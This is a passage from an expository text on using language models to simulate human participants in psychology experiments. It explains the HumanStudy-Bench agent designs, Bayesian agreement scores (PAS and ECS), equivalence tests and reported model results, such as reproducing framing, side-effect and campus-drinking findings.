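Models often answer in sentences, but statistical tests need numbers or choices. A DeepSeek model therefore rewrites each answer in a fixed format. It is instructed to use only what the answer contains and never to fill in a missing value. Ordinary code then runs the original tests and calculates the models' agreement with people. The formatting model has a narrower job than the model that classified obedience in Aher and colleagues' Milgram simulation, but any answer it misread would still enter the results.

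### Four ways to describe a participant

The same experiment can go to a bare language model or to one with a detailed character. Liu and colleagues call the added description the agent design and compare four versions:

1. **No description.** The model receives only the experiment and brief instructions to follow it, answer in the requested format and be concise.
2. **Role instruction.** The prompt adds that the model is taking part in a psychology experiment as a human participant.
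3. **Demographics.** The prompt also gives an age, a gender and an educational background, drawn where possible from what the article reports about its participants. One example is a 21-year-old female college student.
4. **Life story.** A Gemini model writes five or six statements about the participant's personality, routines, home and relationships. One story describes a landscape architect called Christopher Hernandez, who does woodworking at weekends and plays golf with his brother every Sunday.

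Each of these descriptions is a guess about what information a model needs to respond as a particular person would. The guess may be wrong, and a more detailed description can make the answers either more or less accurate. The persona prompts in conversational Turing tests have a different purpose, and include instructions to fool people or to write with typos and slang.

The life-story prompt tells the model twice to let the character's background shape its answers, and the demographic prompt has no such instruction, although Liu and colleagues say in the earlier account that only the description of the participant changes. This slightly weakens the comparison between designs, because a difference between the two could come from the story or from the extra instruction. The third design also varies in strength from study to study. In the false consensus experiments, the participants are Stanford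 undergraduates with no further details.

Rewording a prompt can change the answers even when the information stays the same. Liu and colleagues wrote two other versions of the demographic prompt and tested all three on two models and two studies. The Probability Alignment Score, which measures agreement on whether an effect exists and in which direction, varied by 1 to 13 percentage points across the three versions. The four designs differed by more than this in every case, by 3 to 24 points, but small differences between designs could still be due to wording.

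### Campus drinking, step by step

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately doubt a norm but believe that the others accept it. In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported finding it in Princeton students' attitudes toward drinking. Students rated their own comfort with campus drinking and that of the average student on an 11-point scale, and put the average student 1.71 points higher. The average student's comfort is the average of all students' own ratings, so if the sample was representative, the students overestimated how comfortable their peers were.

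The study suits a text-based test because participants only read questions and give ratings. Liu and colleagues list Schroeder and Prentice (1998) as the follow-up evidence for its three scored hypotheses. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* tested whether discussing the misperception would reduce drinking. Before the discussions, first-year students rated their own comfort and the average student's, the same comparison as in 1993. One hypothesis counts as directly supported and two as related.

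The 1998 study used new participants, but Prentice co-wrote both papers and both samples came from Princeton, so it is weaker confirmation than a different team on another campus could give. Liu and colleagues also cite two 2003 studies by other researchers, which found effect sizes of 1.04 and 0.70. The effect size was 1.31 in the original study and 0.44 in the 1998 study. The 1998 students had just arrived at the university, which may be why their misperception was smaller.

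The 1993 article contains four studies. The benchmark rebuilds three and omits the one that followed students over time. The first rebuilt study has 132 participants and compares students' ratings of themselves with their ratings of the average student. The second has 242 participants, adds a rating of friends, and varies whether students rate themselves or others first. The last has 94 participants and measures students' views on a ban on beer kegs and how far they think those views differ from the norm.

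For the first study, the software creates 132 simulated participants. In the demographic design, one might be a 20-year-old male undergraduate. He reads the original questions and might rate his own comfort at 5 and the average student's at 7. In the life-story design, he would also have friends, hobbies and a weekend routine. The people who check the stories would have to reject one in which he organises keg parties, because that detail would almost determine his answer.

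*Analysis.* The software subtracts one number from the other, which gives a gap of 2 points for this participant. It then averages the gaps, runs the original study's test and compares the two results. The median gap in the simulations was 0.63 points, in the same direction as the human gap but just over a third of its size.

### What the selection leaves out

The experiments must work without special equipment, which rules out measuring heart rate, hormones and brain activity, and therefore most direct measures of stress or fear. Experiments that depend on sights, sounds or another person's physical presence are hard to put into text without changing them. Reaction-time tests, such as the word-recognition task that French proposed, are also hard to adapt because a model's reply time depends on the computer it runs on. A high score is therefore evidence about stated choices and judgements,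 but provides little evidence about perception or bodily reactions.

Screening for well-supported effects selects mostly experiments in which people showed an effect, so the benchmark has few chances to detect effects that appear in machines but not in people. For example, it might never reveal that a model responds to every change of wording, including changes that people ignore. Adding experiments in which large human samples showed no effect would help to expose such differences.

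The original participants were mainly university students in the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. The only exception is the study of intentional action, whose participants were 120 people in a Manhattan park. Some of the later evidence is broader, including a replication in 19 countries, but most of it also comes from Western, educated populations. Someone who wanted to simulate farmers in Kenya or pensioners in Japan would need human results from those groups, regardless of the life stories in the prompts. The age of the studies also matters, because a model that reproduced the drinking study perfectly would match Princeton students of the early 1990s, whose attitudes to alcohol may differ from those of students today.

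## Scoring agreement in direction and in size

After the simulated participants have answered, researchers need a rule for scoring how well the machine's statistics agree with the human ones. The simplest rule counts a match when both results are statistically significant or neither is. Suppose the human result has a p-value of 0.049 and the machine's has 0.051. The strength of the evidence is almost identical, but the results count as a disagreement because the p-values fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. P-values of 0.049 and 0.000001 would count as a match, even though the second is much stronger evidence.

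The rule also ignores direction. If the loss wording in the disease problem made people gamble more and the machine gamble less, both results could be significant and would count as a match. A machine that gives the same answers in every condition can also score well. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, examined 156 comparisons from an archive of American survey experiments. The human result was not significant in 93 of them, so such a machine would agree with people 60 per cent of the time.

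### From evidence to a probability

Liu and colleagues replace the threshold with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF = P(data, if there is an effect) / P(data, if there is no effect)

A Bayes factor of 3 means that the data are three times as probable if the effect exists. A value of 1/3 means they are three times as probable if it doesn't, so a Bayes factor can provide evidence for the absence of an effect, which a p-value cannot. Turning it into a probability requires an assumption about how likely the effect was before anyone saw the data. Liu and colleagues treat the two possibilities as equally likely, which gives:

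π = BF / (1 + BF)

A Bayes factor of 1 then becomes a probability of 0.5, 3 becomes 0.75, and 49 becomes 0.98.

For experiments that compare proportions, the benchmark uses an approximation that is simple enough to work by hand:

BF ≈ exp[(χ² − df × ln *n*) / 2]

Here *n* is the number of participants, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if the conditions made no difference. The degrees of freedom (df) equal 1 when there are two conditions and two possible answers. The original disease problem had 307 participants and a χ² of about 77. Since ln 307 is 5.7, the Bayes factor is exp(35.7), or more than 10¹⁵, and the probability of an effect is practically 1.

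In a sample of the same size, a p-value of 0.049 corresponds to a χ² of 3.88 and a p-value of 0.051 to 3.81. Both give a 0.28 probability that there is an effect, so the artificial disagreement disappears. Even the significant result makes an effect less likely than not, because a difference that barely reaches significance among 307 people is small. Under the approximation, such a difference is more typical of no effect than of the range of effects that might have existed.

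### The Probability Alignment Score

The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) is the probability that the human and machine data come from the same state of affairs. In its simplest form there are two states, effect and no effect:

PAS = π(human) × π(machine) + [1 − π(human)] × [1 − π(machine)]

The first product is the probability that both populations show the effect, and the second is the probability that neither does. Liu and colleagues gave an example in their February 2026 account, using the false consensus study. The human result was an *F* statistic of 49.1, where *F* compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them. This makes the effect practically certain. An imagined machine result of *F* = 1.2 has a Bayes factor of about 0.15 and a probability of 0.13, so the PAS is 0.13. (The account itself prints 0.20, which does not follow from its formula.)

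Two states are not enough, because a machine with a strong effect in the wrong direction would score almost 1. The benchmark therefore divides the probability of an effect between positive and negative directions:

- π(null) = 1 / (1 + BF)
- π(positive) = BF / (1 + BF) × P(the effect is positive, if it exists)
- π(negative) = BF / (1 + BF) × P(the effect is negative, if it exists)

If the machine's *F* of 1.2 came from a difference in the human direction, that direction would be about 86 per cent likely. The 0.13 would divide into 0.11 for a positive effect and 0.02 for a negative one. The full score adds the probabilities that both populations are in the same state:

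PAS = π₊(human) × π₊(machine) + π₋(human) × π₋(machine) + π₀(human) × π₀(machine)

Suppose the human data give probabilities of 0.98 for a positive effect, 0 for a negative one and 0.02 for none.

| Machine result | Positive | Negative | Null | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same evidence as people | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Weak evidence in the human direction | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Probably no effect | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
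| Clear effect in the opposite direction | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | Below 0.001 |

For the weak result, the sum is 0.98 × 0.50 + 0 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.45, or 0.499. A score of 0.50 here means that the machine's data are inconclusive, not that its effect is half the size of the human one.

The score is less informative when the human evidence is less conclusive. If the human data made all three states equally likely, every machine would score exactly one third. Some hypotheses, such as a prediction that several groups will differ in some way, have no direction, so the benchmark uses the two-state form for them.

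Multiplying the probabilities assumes that uncertainty about people and uncertainty about the machine are independent. In February, Liu and colleagues justified this assumption by arguing that models do not learn from the original participants' individual responses. Their later paper presents it as an assumption of the statistical model.

### The Effect Consistency Score

A machine can reproduce the direction of every effect and still exaggerate all of them. The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) measures whether the effect sizes match. It is Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, a 1989 statistic for judging how closely one set of measurements reproduces another.

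The effects first have to be on a common scale, so Liu and colleagues convert nearly all of them to Cohen's *d*. In the disease problem, the odds of choosing the sure option were 0.72/0.28, or 2.57, under the gain wording and 0.22/0.78, or 0.28, under the loss wording, a ratio of 9.1. Multiplying the natural logarithm of this ratio by √3/π (here π is the constant pi) gives a *d* of about 1.22, a little above the *h* of 1.05 for the same data.

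The score compares the list of human effects with the list of machine effects:

ECS = ρ × C = 2 × cov / [var(machine) + var(human) + (mean(machine) − mean(human))²]

The correlation, ρ, is high when the effects that are large in people are also large in the machine. The calibration factor, C, is 1 when the two lists of effects have the same mean and spread, and falls as their means or spreads diverge. The covariance, cov, measures how much the two lists vary together.

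Suppose three human effects are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, and a machine doubles each of them to 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The means are 0.7 for people and 1.4 for the machine, so the squared difference is 0.49.
2. The variances are 0.14 and 0.56, and the covariance is 0.28.
3. ECS = (2 × 0.28) / (0.56 + 0.14 + 0.49) = 0.56 / 1.19 = 0.47.

The correlation is a perfect 1, because the machine's effects are in exact proportion to the human ones. All of the loss comes from calibration. Other errors produce different combinations:

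| Machine effects | Error | Correlation | Calibration | ECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 1.2, 2.4 | All doubled | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.15, 0.3, 0.6 | All halved | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.8, 1.1, 1.7 | All 0.5 too large | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.6, 1.2, 0.3 | Right sizes on the wrong effects | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Effects that are double or half the published size get the same score. Replications typically find effects half the published size, and if people today showed effects that small, they would also score 0.47. A low ECS can therefore mean that the machine is wrong or that the published estimates were too large.

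Cohen's *d* depends on the spread of individual answers, so it can also hide a difference between human and simulated results, or create one. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite several studies in which models' answers varied less than people's. A machine with the same average gap as people but half the spread would have twice the effect size. In the campus drinking study, the simulated gap was much smaller than the human one, but the two standardised effects would be equal if the simulated ratings varied less by the same proportion. Anyone using a simulation to predict ratings should check the raw gap as well.

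Mixing effects from different kinds of statistical test could distort the comparison, so Liu and colleagues also calculated the ECS separately for each of the main kinds. On average, these scores stayed within the range they had found for the pooled data.

### Averaging over unequal studies

Liu and colleagues average the PAS across the statistical tests of each hypothesis, then across the hypotheses in each study, and finally across the 12 studies, so every study counts equally regardless of how many tests or hypotheses it has. The result is the expected proportion of agreement between human and machine conclusions.

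Equal weights for studies are meant to keep a few large studies from dominating the benchmark score, as they would under the usual method of combining studies, which gives more weight to larger samples. But a hypothesis then counts for less when its study has more of them. The only scored hypothesis from the prisoner's dilemma study counts for a twelfth of the total, while each of the six representativeness hypotheses counts for a seventy-second. The prisoner's dilemma, minimal groups and bargaining studies together contribute four hypotheses and a quarter of the overall PAS. None of those four has direct support from later research, so that quarter rests on the weaker kind of evidence.

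In February, Liu and colleagues averaged test scores on a logarithmic scale, which gave extreme scores more influence. Scores of 0.999 and 0.10 would average 0.91 by that method but 0.55 by the ordinary average used in the later paper, so PAS figures from the two versions are not comparable.

ECS is calculated differently because a correlation needs several effects. The benchmark puts all the tests with usable effect sizes into one calculation, weighted so that each study again counts equally. To find out which effects a machine gets wrong, a researcher has to compare the effect sizes one by one, because the overall ECS doesn't show this.

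### What counts as a high score

Even a faithful repeat of the human studies would score below 1. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 repeats of each scored test with the original sample sizes, treating the published effect as the true one. The repeats had an average PAS of 0.848 and an ECS of 0.972.

The PAS is lower because some of the published evidence is not very strong. If, based on the human data, the probability of a positive effect is 0.80 and the probability of no effect is 0.20, a machine with the same probabilities would score only 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68. Liu and colleagues had earlier assumed that the highest realistic PAS was close to 1. Their earlier figure for ECS was 0.928, calculated by adding sampling noise to both sides of the comparison.

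Real people would probably score lower than both reference values. The simulated repeats start from the published effects, and real repeats often find smaller ones. A weaker effect is more likely to look like no effect in a small sample, which lowers the PAS, and the ECS falls when effects are smaller in general. The best reference would be the scores of a new group of people who took all 12 studies in the same text form as the machine.

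At the other end of the scale, a PAS of 0.5 is not what a machine would get by guessing. Random answers usually don't differ between conditions, so most results would be null, as in the third row of the PAS table. Such a result scores 0.07 against a clear human effect. Against an equally clear human null, with the same probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, it scores 0.82. The average then depends on how many of the human findings are null:

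| Share of human findings that are null | Approximate PAS for random answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.44 |

This is a simplification, because some tests compare answers with a fixed value instead of comparing two conditions, and random answers may then produce a strong effect by accident. But the table shows why PAS values from different sets of experiments cannot be compared directly. In HumanStudy-Bench, where most of the human findings are clear effects, a score of 0.5 is well above what random answers would usually get and well below what a faithful replication would get. Liu and colleagues report a highest PAS of 0.589 for any model.

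The lower reference for ECS is about 0, because random answers give effects close to zero that are unrelated to the human effects.

### Assumptions about the effect, and the number of participants

For experiments that compare averages, the Bayes factor also depends on the assumed likely size of an effect, if there is one. Liu and colleagues assume a distribution centred on zero in which half of the possible effects lie between −0.707 and 0.707 in Cohen's *d*. They recalculated the scores of all 40 combinations of model and agent design with 0.707 replaced by values as low as 0.5 and as high as 1.0. No score changed by more than 0.007, and the ranking stayed almost the same.

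The assumption that an effect and no effect are equally likely beforehand matters more. Treating an effect as three times as likely as no effect changed individual scores by up to 0.059, and treating it as a third as likely changed them by up to 0.039. The resulting rankings still had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original order. The broad order of the models is therefore fairly secure, but a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two models means little.

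The number of simulated participants can change the result far more, even when the machine's behaviour stays the same. Suppose 60 per cent of them choose the sure option under the gain wording of the disease problem and 50 per cent under the loss wording. With the original 307 participants, χ² is about 3.1 and the probability of an effect is 0.21. Since the human effect is practically certain, the PAS is about 0.20. With 3,070 participants and the same percentages, χ² is 31, the Bayes factor is nearly 100,000 and the PAS is almost 1.

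This is why the benchmark uses the original sample sizes, but that does not make PAS a pure measure of direction. A machine with a real but weak effect will look much like one with no effect in a small study, yet may score close to the maximum in a large one. Researchers who want to know only whether a machine responds in the human direction should run more participants and report the result separately, as an estimate with its margin of error.

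### Counting replications and comparing sizes

Many researchers use simpler scores than PAS and ECS. The table applies several of these to the human effects of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, assuming very large samples of both people and simulated participants.

| Score | Machine doubles every effect | Machine halves every effect | Machine shows no effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of effects replicated | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
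| PAS | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | Almost 0 |
| Correlation of effect sizes | 1 | 1 | Undefined |
| ECS | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Reduction in squared error | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Equivalent within 0.20 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The share of effects replicated, the easiest measure to understand, is usually the proportion of significant human effects for which the machine also gives a significant result in the same direction. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of main effects but only 46 to 63 per cent of interactions, in which the effect of one condition depends on another. This measure ignores human null results, so a machine that responds strongly to everything will score well. Hullman and colleagues report that, in the same line of work, models produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects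 that were not significant in people. PAS counts both failures to replicate human effects and significant results where people showed none, as long as the benchmark contains enough human null results to reveal the latter.

*KnowSim* (2026), which evaluates simulated users of AI assistants, scores only direction. It compares conditions in pairs and counts how often the simulated difference has the same sign as the human one, leaving out human differences too small to have a clear direction. Guessing would score 50 per cent, which makes the result easy to interpret. The score also needs no significance threshold for the simulated differences, but a trivial difference then counts as much as a large one.

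A correlation between human and machine effect sizes shows whether the effects that are larger in people also tend to be larger in the machine. This is useful for choosing which of several interventions to test on people. Hullman and colleagues describe correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.85 in two large collections of experiments, but the models overestimated the human effects in both. The correlation doesn't reflect such overestimates, because doubling every machine effect leaves it unchanged.

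A high correlation can hide large errors in the size of predicted effects. Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted the relative sizes of effects well but their absolute sizes poorly. In their archive, its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the human effects, but their squared error was only 10 per cent lower than that of a forecast of zero for every effect. Rescaling the predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments increased the reduction to 66 per cent.

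Reduction in squared error also distinguishes between doubling every effect and halving it, which ECS does not. Predicting double the true effects is exactly as inaccurate as predicting no effects, while predicting half of them removes three-quarters of the error. This may be the more useful measure for planning a study, because it shows whether the machine's figures are better than having none.

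### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test can show that a machine's effect is close enough to the human one for a particular purpose. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, and the machine passes only if the data rule out a difference larger than that. Failing to find a significant difference between the two effects does not show that they are close enough.

The usual version runs two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the machine's effect is too large and one against the possibility that it is too small. Under the usual 5 per cent threshold, the machine passes if:

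|machine effect − human effect| + 1.645 × SE < margin

SE is the standard error of the difference and reflects the uncertainty in both samples. Adding simulated participants reduces only the machine's part of it. Shao and colleagues calculate that an experiment with two equal groups needs about 136 people in each before any machine can pass at a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, and about 540 at 0.10. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests a margin of 0.05 for standardised effects, which by the same formula would require more than 2,100 people per group. The original disease problem had only about 150 per group, so strict equivalence cannot be shown for much of the classic literature.

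Even with large samples, a machine that shows no effect will be close to the human result if the human effect is very small. In one experiment that Shao and colleagues reconstructed, people read that 79 per cent of Americans think the country should try to fight global warming. The message changed their intentions to speak publicly about the subject by only 0.007 standard deviations. A machine with no response would pass at any margin above 0.053. Two models whose intention scores moved slightly in the opposite direction passed at the chosen margin of 0.10.

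Their remedy is to check whether an effect of zero would also pass. GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons in the archive at a margin of 0.20, but an effect of zero would also have passed on 42 of those. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 responded as people did, because a machine that ignored the conditions would be expected to produce only about 1.6 such passes.

Liu and colleagues also ran an ordinary test of whether human and machine effects were equal across the whole benchmark. It rejected equality for every model, with p-values below 0.001. This is good evidence that no model behaved exactly like the published samples, but the test cannot rank the models, so the researchers preferred continuous scores.

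### Comparing whole sets of answers

All of these scores reduce an experiment to its effects. Another approach compares the full distributions of answers. Suppose half of a group of people answer 2 on a ten-point scale and half answer 8, while every simulated participant answers 5. Both groups average 5, but the earth mover's distance, which measures how far answers would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other, is 3 points. This comparison would detect the lack of variety that Aher and colleagues found in their simulated crowds, even if the differences between conditions were right.

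Matching the spread of human answers requires the individual answers, or at least a count of how many people gave each one, and many older articles report only summaries. Liu and colleagues argued in February that this kind of matching rewards a machine for copying variation unrelated to the hypothesis. In a later paper, they accept that the variation can be meaningful behaviour. It usually is meaningful in a simulated market or electorate, because the outcome may depend on a minority who differ from the average.

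*SimBench* is broader than a set of classic effects. It combines 20 datasets, on subjects from moral decisions to economic choices, into a score out of 100 for how faithfully a model simulates people. The score makes models easy to compare, but it does not show whether a model responds to a particular change of wording as people do.

Researchers who have repeated answers from the same people can also test predictions about individuals. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that built simulations of 1,000 people from long interviews. The simulations predicted those people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Dividing the simulations' accuracy by people's own consistency is sensible, since nobody can expect a machine to predict a person better than that person's own earlier answers do.

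Accurate answers do not guarantee accurate effects. If a machine's ratings are 0.2 points too high in one condition and 0.2 too low in the other, these small errors together change the effect by 0.4 points, which may be as large as the effect itself. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate, yet the estimated relationship was off by about 30 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

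## How closely language models reproduce human effects

Language models reproduce the direction of many human effects but the size of far fewer. They get the direction right for about half of the effects on HumanStudy-Bench and about three-quarters of those in a larger collection of more recent experiments.

### Scores on HumanStudy-Bench

Liu and colleagues ran their 12 reconstructed studies on ten models, each with four agent designs and 6,588 simulated participants per combination. All ten models are smaller or older than the leading models of December 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, for instance, are the small, cheap members of their families. The table gives each model's Probability Alignment Score (PAS) under the four designs and its best Effect Consistency Score (ECS) across them.

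| Model | No description | Role instruction | Demographics | Life story | Best ECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.515 | 0.501 | 0.539 | 0.589 | 0.292 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.542 | 0.475 | 0.539 | 0.476 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3 Next 80b | 0.514 | 0.516 | 0.509 | 0.518 | 0.159 |
| Gemma 4 26b | 0.489 | 0.473 | 0.511 | 0.442 | 0.146 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.462 | 0.428 | 0.458 | 0.484 | 0.208 |
| GPT OSS 20b | 0.437 | 0.406 | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.193 |
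| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.433 | 0.428 | 0.450 | 0.448 | 0.148 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.440 | 0.432 | 0.427 | 0.394 | 0.228 |
| GPT OSS 120b | 0.359 | 0.397 | 0.422 | 0.472 | 0.123 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.404 | 0.372 | 0.449 | 0.421 | 0.182 |

The language models' PAS ranges from 0.359 to 0.589, while a simulated repeat of the human studies would average 0.848. The gap is much wider for effect sizes, where the models' best ECS is 0.292 and a simulated repeat would score 0.972.

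The models agreed with people almost completely on some tests and hardly at all on others. A quarter of the individual scores were above 0.9 and 31 per cent were below 0.1, so an overall PAS of about 0.5 does not mean that the evidence was inconclusive on every test.

Success in one area did not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 with a role instruction scored 0.62 on social psychology studies but only 0.26 on games between players. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on individual thinking, GPT-5 Nano on games and GPT OSS 120b on social psychology. Scores averaged 0.18 lower on games than on social psychology, though the two groups of studies also differ in the kinds of effect they contain.

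Where the human data favoured an effect in a particular direction, half of the simulated results favoured no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. When the direction was right, 54 per cent of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size, excluding cases where the human effect was too small for a meaningful comparison. Overestimates were more common than underestimates. Published effects already tend to be too large, so many of these simulated effects would probably look even more exaggerated if compared with effects measured in people today.

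The models' errors in effect size did not follow a simple pattern. GPT-5 Nano with a role instruction had the best ECS. Its calibration factor was about 0.96, so its effects had nearly the same average and spread as the human effects, but the correlation between the two was only about 0.30. The model produced large and small effects in roughly the right proportions but often in the wrong experiments, so no single correction factor would fix its errors.

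### Framing, side effects and campus drinking

In the disease problem, most combinations of model and agent design favoured the sure option under both wordings, so they did not reproduce the reversal that people show.

The simulations of the intentional action study showed the opposite error. Among people, 82 per cent judged that the company chairman had caused a harmful side effect on purpose, and 23 per cent said the same of a helpful one. The median figures across the simulations were 95.7 per cent and 0 per cent. The difference between the harmful and helpful cases, measured by Cohen's *h*, is about 1.27 for people and about 2.72 for the simulations. The models reproduced a well-known quirk of human judgement, but with almost none of the disagreement found among people.

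In the campus drinking study, the models' median gap was 0.63 points, compared with 1.71 in people. A campaign planner using the simulation would learn that students misjudge their peers but would greatly underestimate by how much.

### What more detailed descriptions change

Each agent design adds something to the previous one, so Liu and colleagues could measure how each addition changed the PAS of each of the 45 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as better or worse if its average score across the ten models changed by more than 0.02.

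| Addition to the prompt | Average change in PAS | Better | Worse | Little change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role instruction | −0.017 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Demographic details | +0.034 | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Life story | −0.007 | 15 | 11 | 19 |

Telling a model to answer as a human participant did not make it more human-like on average. Demographic details raised the scores of eight of the ten models, a result unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010). However, the gain was uneven across the twelve studies. When the researchers accounted for the possibility of having picked different studies, the 95 per cent interval for the gain ran from −0.008 to 0.076, which includes zero, so the details might not help in other experiments.

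The average effect of a life story is close to zero because gains and losses cancel out. For Gemini 3 Flash, replacing the demographic description with a life story raised the score for individual thinking from 0.62 to 0.67 but lowered the score for games from 0.45 to 0.20. Choosing life stories because they work well on judgement tasks would therefore make its simulation of bargaining worse. The effect also depends on the model. Compared with no description, life stories raised GPT OSS 120b's overall score by 0.113 and lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.046.

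Liu and colleagues also tried mixing models, using one of the ten, chosen at random, to simulate each participant. The mixture had a PAS of 0.522 and an ECS of 0.192. On each score, only one of the ten models did better alone. The mixture may have done well partly because ten models are less likely than one to give the same answer every time.

### Larger collections of experiments

Other researchers have covered far more than twelve studies but checked each effect less closely. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 experiments from leading social science journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Participants in these experiments read about an invented situation, often at work, and respond to it. The paper appeared in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025.

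The three models replicated 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects and 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions. Measured on the Fisher *z* scale, a transformed correlation, the simulated effects were two to three times as large as the human ones. Replication rates were lower for experiments on race, gender and ethics. Li Ning, who led the team, reports in Tsinghua University's account of the project, *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, that the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms.

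When the original study found no significant effect, the models still produced one in 68 to 83 per cent of cases. This makes the high replication rate much less informative. If human studies tested 200 effects and found 100 of them, a model at the middle of the two ranges would reproduce about 77 of those 100 and also produce about 75 of the others. A significant result from the simulation would then match the human finding only about half the time. Some of the extra effects may be real effects that the original studies missed, because human answers are noisy and many samples are small, but nobody can tell which without rerunning the experiments on people.

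Li attributes both the exaggeration and the extra effects to the fact that people get distracted and differ from one another, while a model is essentially the same each time researchers call it. The model's more uniform answers inflate Cohen's *d* even when the difference between conditions matches the human one.

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026), Ye, Huo and colleagues compared leading general-purpose models with Chiron, a model they had trained on human questionnaires, personal writing and experimental results. Part of the training used invented respondents whose answers matched the published averages and spreads of 63 studies. The general-purpose models made very large errors in effect size. On 25 effects from experiments kept out of Chiron's training, their estimates of Cohen's *d* were off by 1.25 to 3.90 on average, compared with 0.22 for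 Chiron. Chiron also got the direction right in 38 of 42 comparisons. Its smaller errors suggest that much of the exaggeration comes from how developers train chatbots, and that training on human data can reduce it.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues ran the largest test on American survey experiments in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Nature, 2026). They built an archive of 70 experiments on nationally representative samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated how a range of Americans would respond in each condition, and the researchers calculated the effects from the simulated responses. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, including those from studies unpublished when the model's training data ended, and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. In a second archive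 of 606 effects from 15 megastudies (very large experiments that test many interventions at once), the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4 overestimated the effects here too. In a commentary on the study, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology puts the predicted effects at around twice the real ones. He also notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat better for white and Republican respondents. A fairly uniform error like this is easier to correct than GPT-5 Nano's errors on HumanStudy-Bench, because halving the predictions would roughly remove it.

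### Newer models on single experiments

Experiments with individual human answers allow a closer comparison. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Adnan Hoq and Tim Weninger, April 2026) used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these, 244 saw a label on each headline with an AI system's assessment of its accuracy. For every human rating, the researchers wrote a prompt with the person's political affiliation, any other known details about them, the headline and the label if there was one. Three models then rated the headlines from these prompts.

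| Measure | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra points for headlines from one's own side over the other side's | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | About 0 |
| Share of variation due to the labels | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| Correlation with people's changes in rating across 63 combinations of headline, affiliation and label | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

All three models responded to the labels, so a simple count of replicated effects would score each as a success. But the labels had more than fifty times as much effect on Llama's ratings as on people's, while GPT-5.2 came close to the human figure. Politics had no effect on Llama's ratings. All three models ran at temperature zero, which removes random variation from the answers and could inflate an effect's share of the remaining variation. This cannot fully explain Llama's result, because GPT-5.2 ran at the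 same setting.

GPT-5.2's good result does not mean that newer models match people in general. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested the flagship and the light model from each of six providers, three from English-speaking countries and three from China. 48 Chinese university students read 24 everyday stories in which one person helps another. Some students judged the events from the helper's perspective and others from the recipient's. Each model read the same Chinese texts 30 times.

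Most models exaggerated the effect of the situation. People's ratings differed by 1.33 points between stories with a pressing need and stories in which the need had already been met, and 11 of the 12 models showed a larger difference. The models also responded too weakly to point of view. People rated gratitude 0.76 points higher from the point of view of the person helped, while the models' gaps ranged from 0.05 to 0.73, and 11 of the 12 were reliably smaller than the human gap. Giving the model an identity in the prompt added only 0.10 points to its gap on average, compared with an average shortfall of 0.44. An overall score could hide these opposite errors, which occurred in the same stories.

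### Simulated groups

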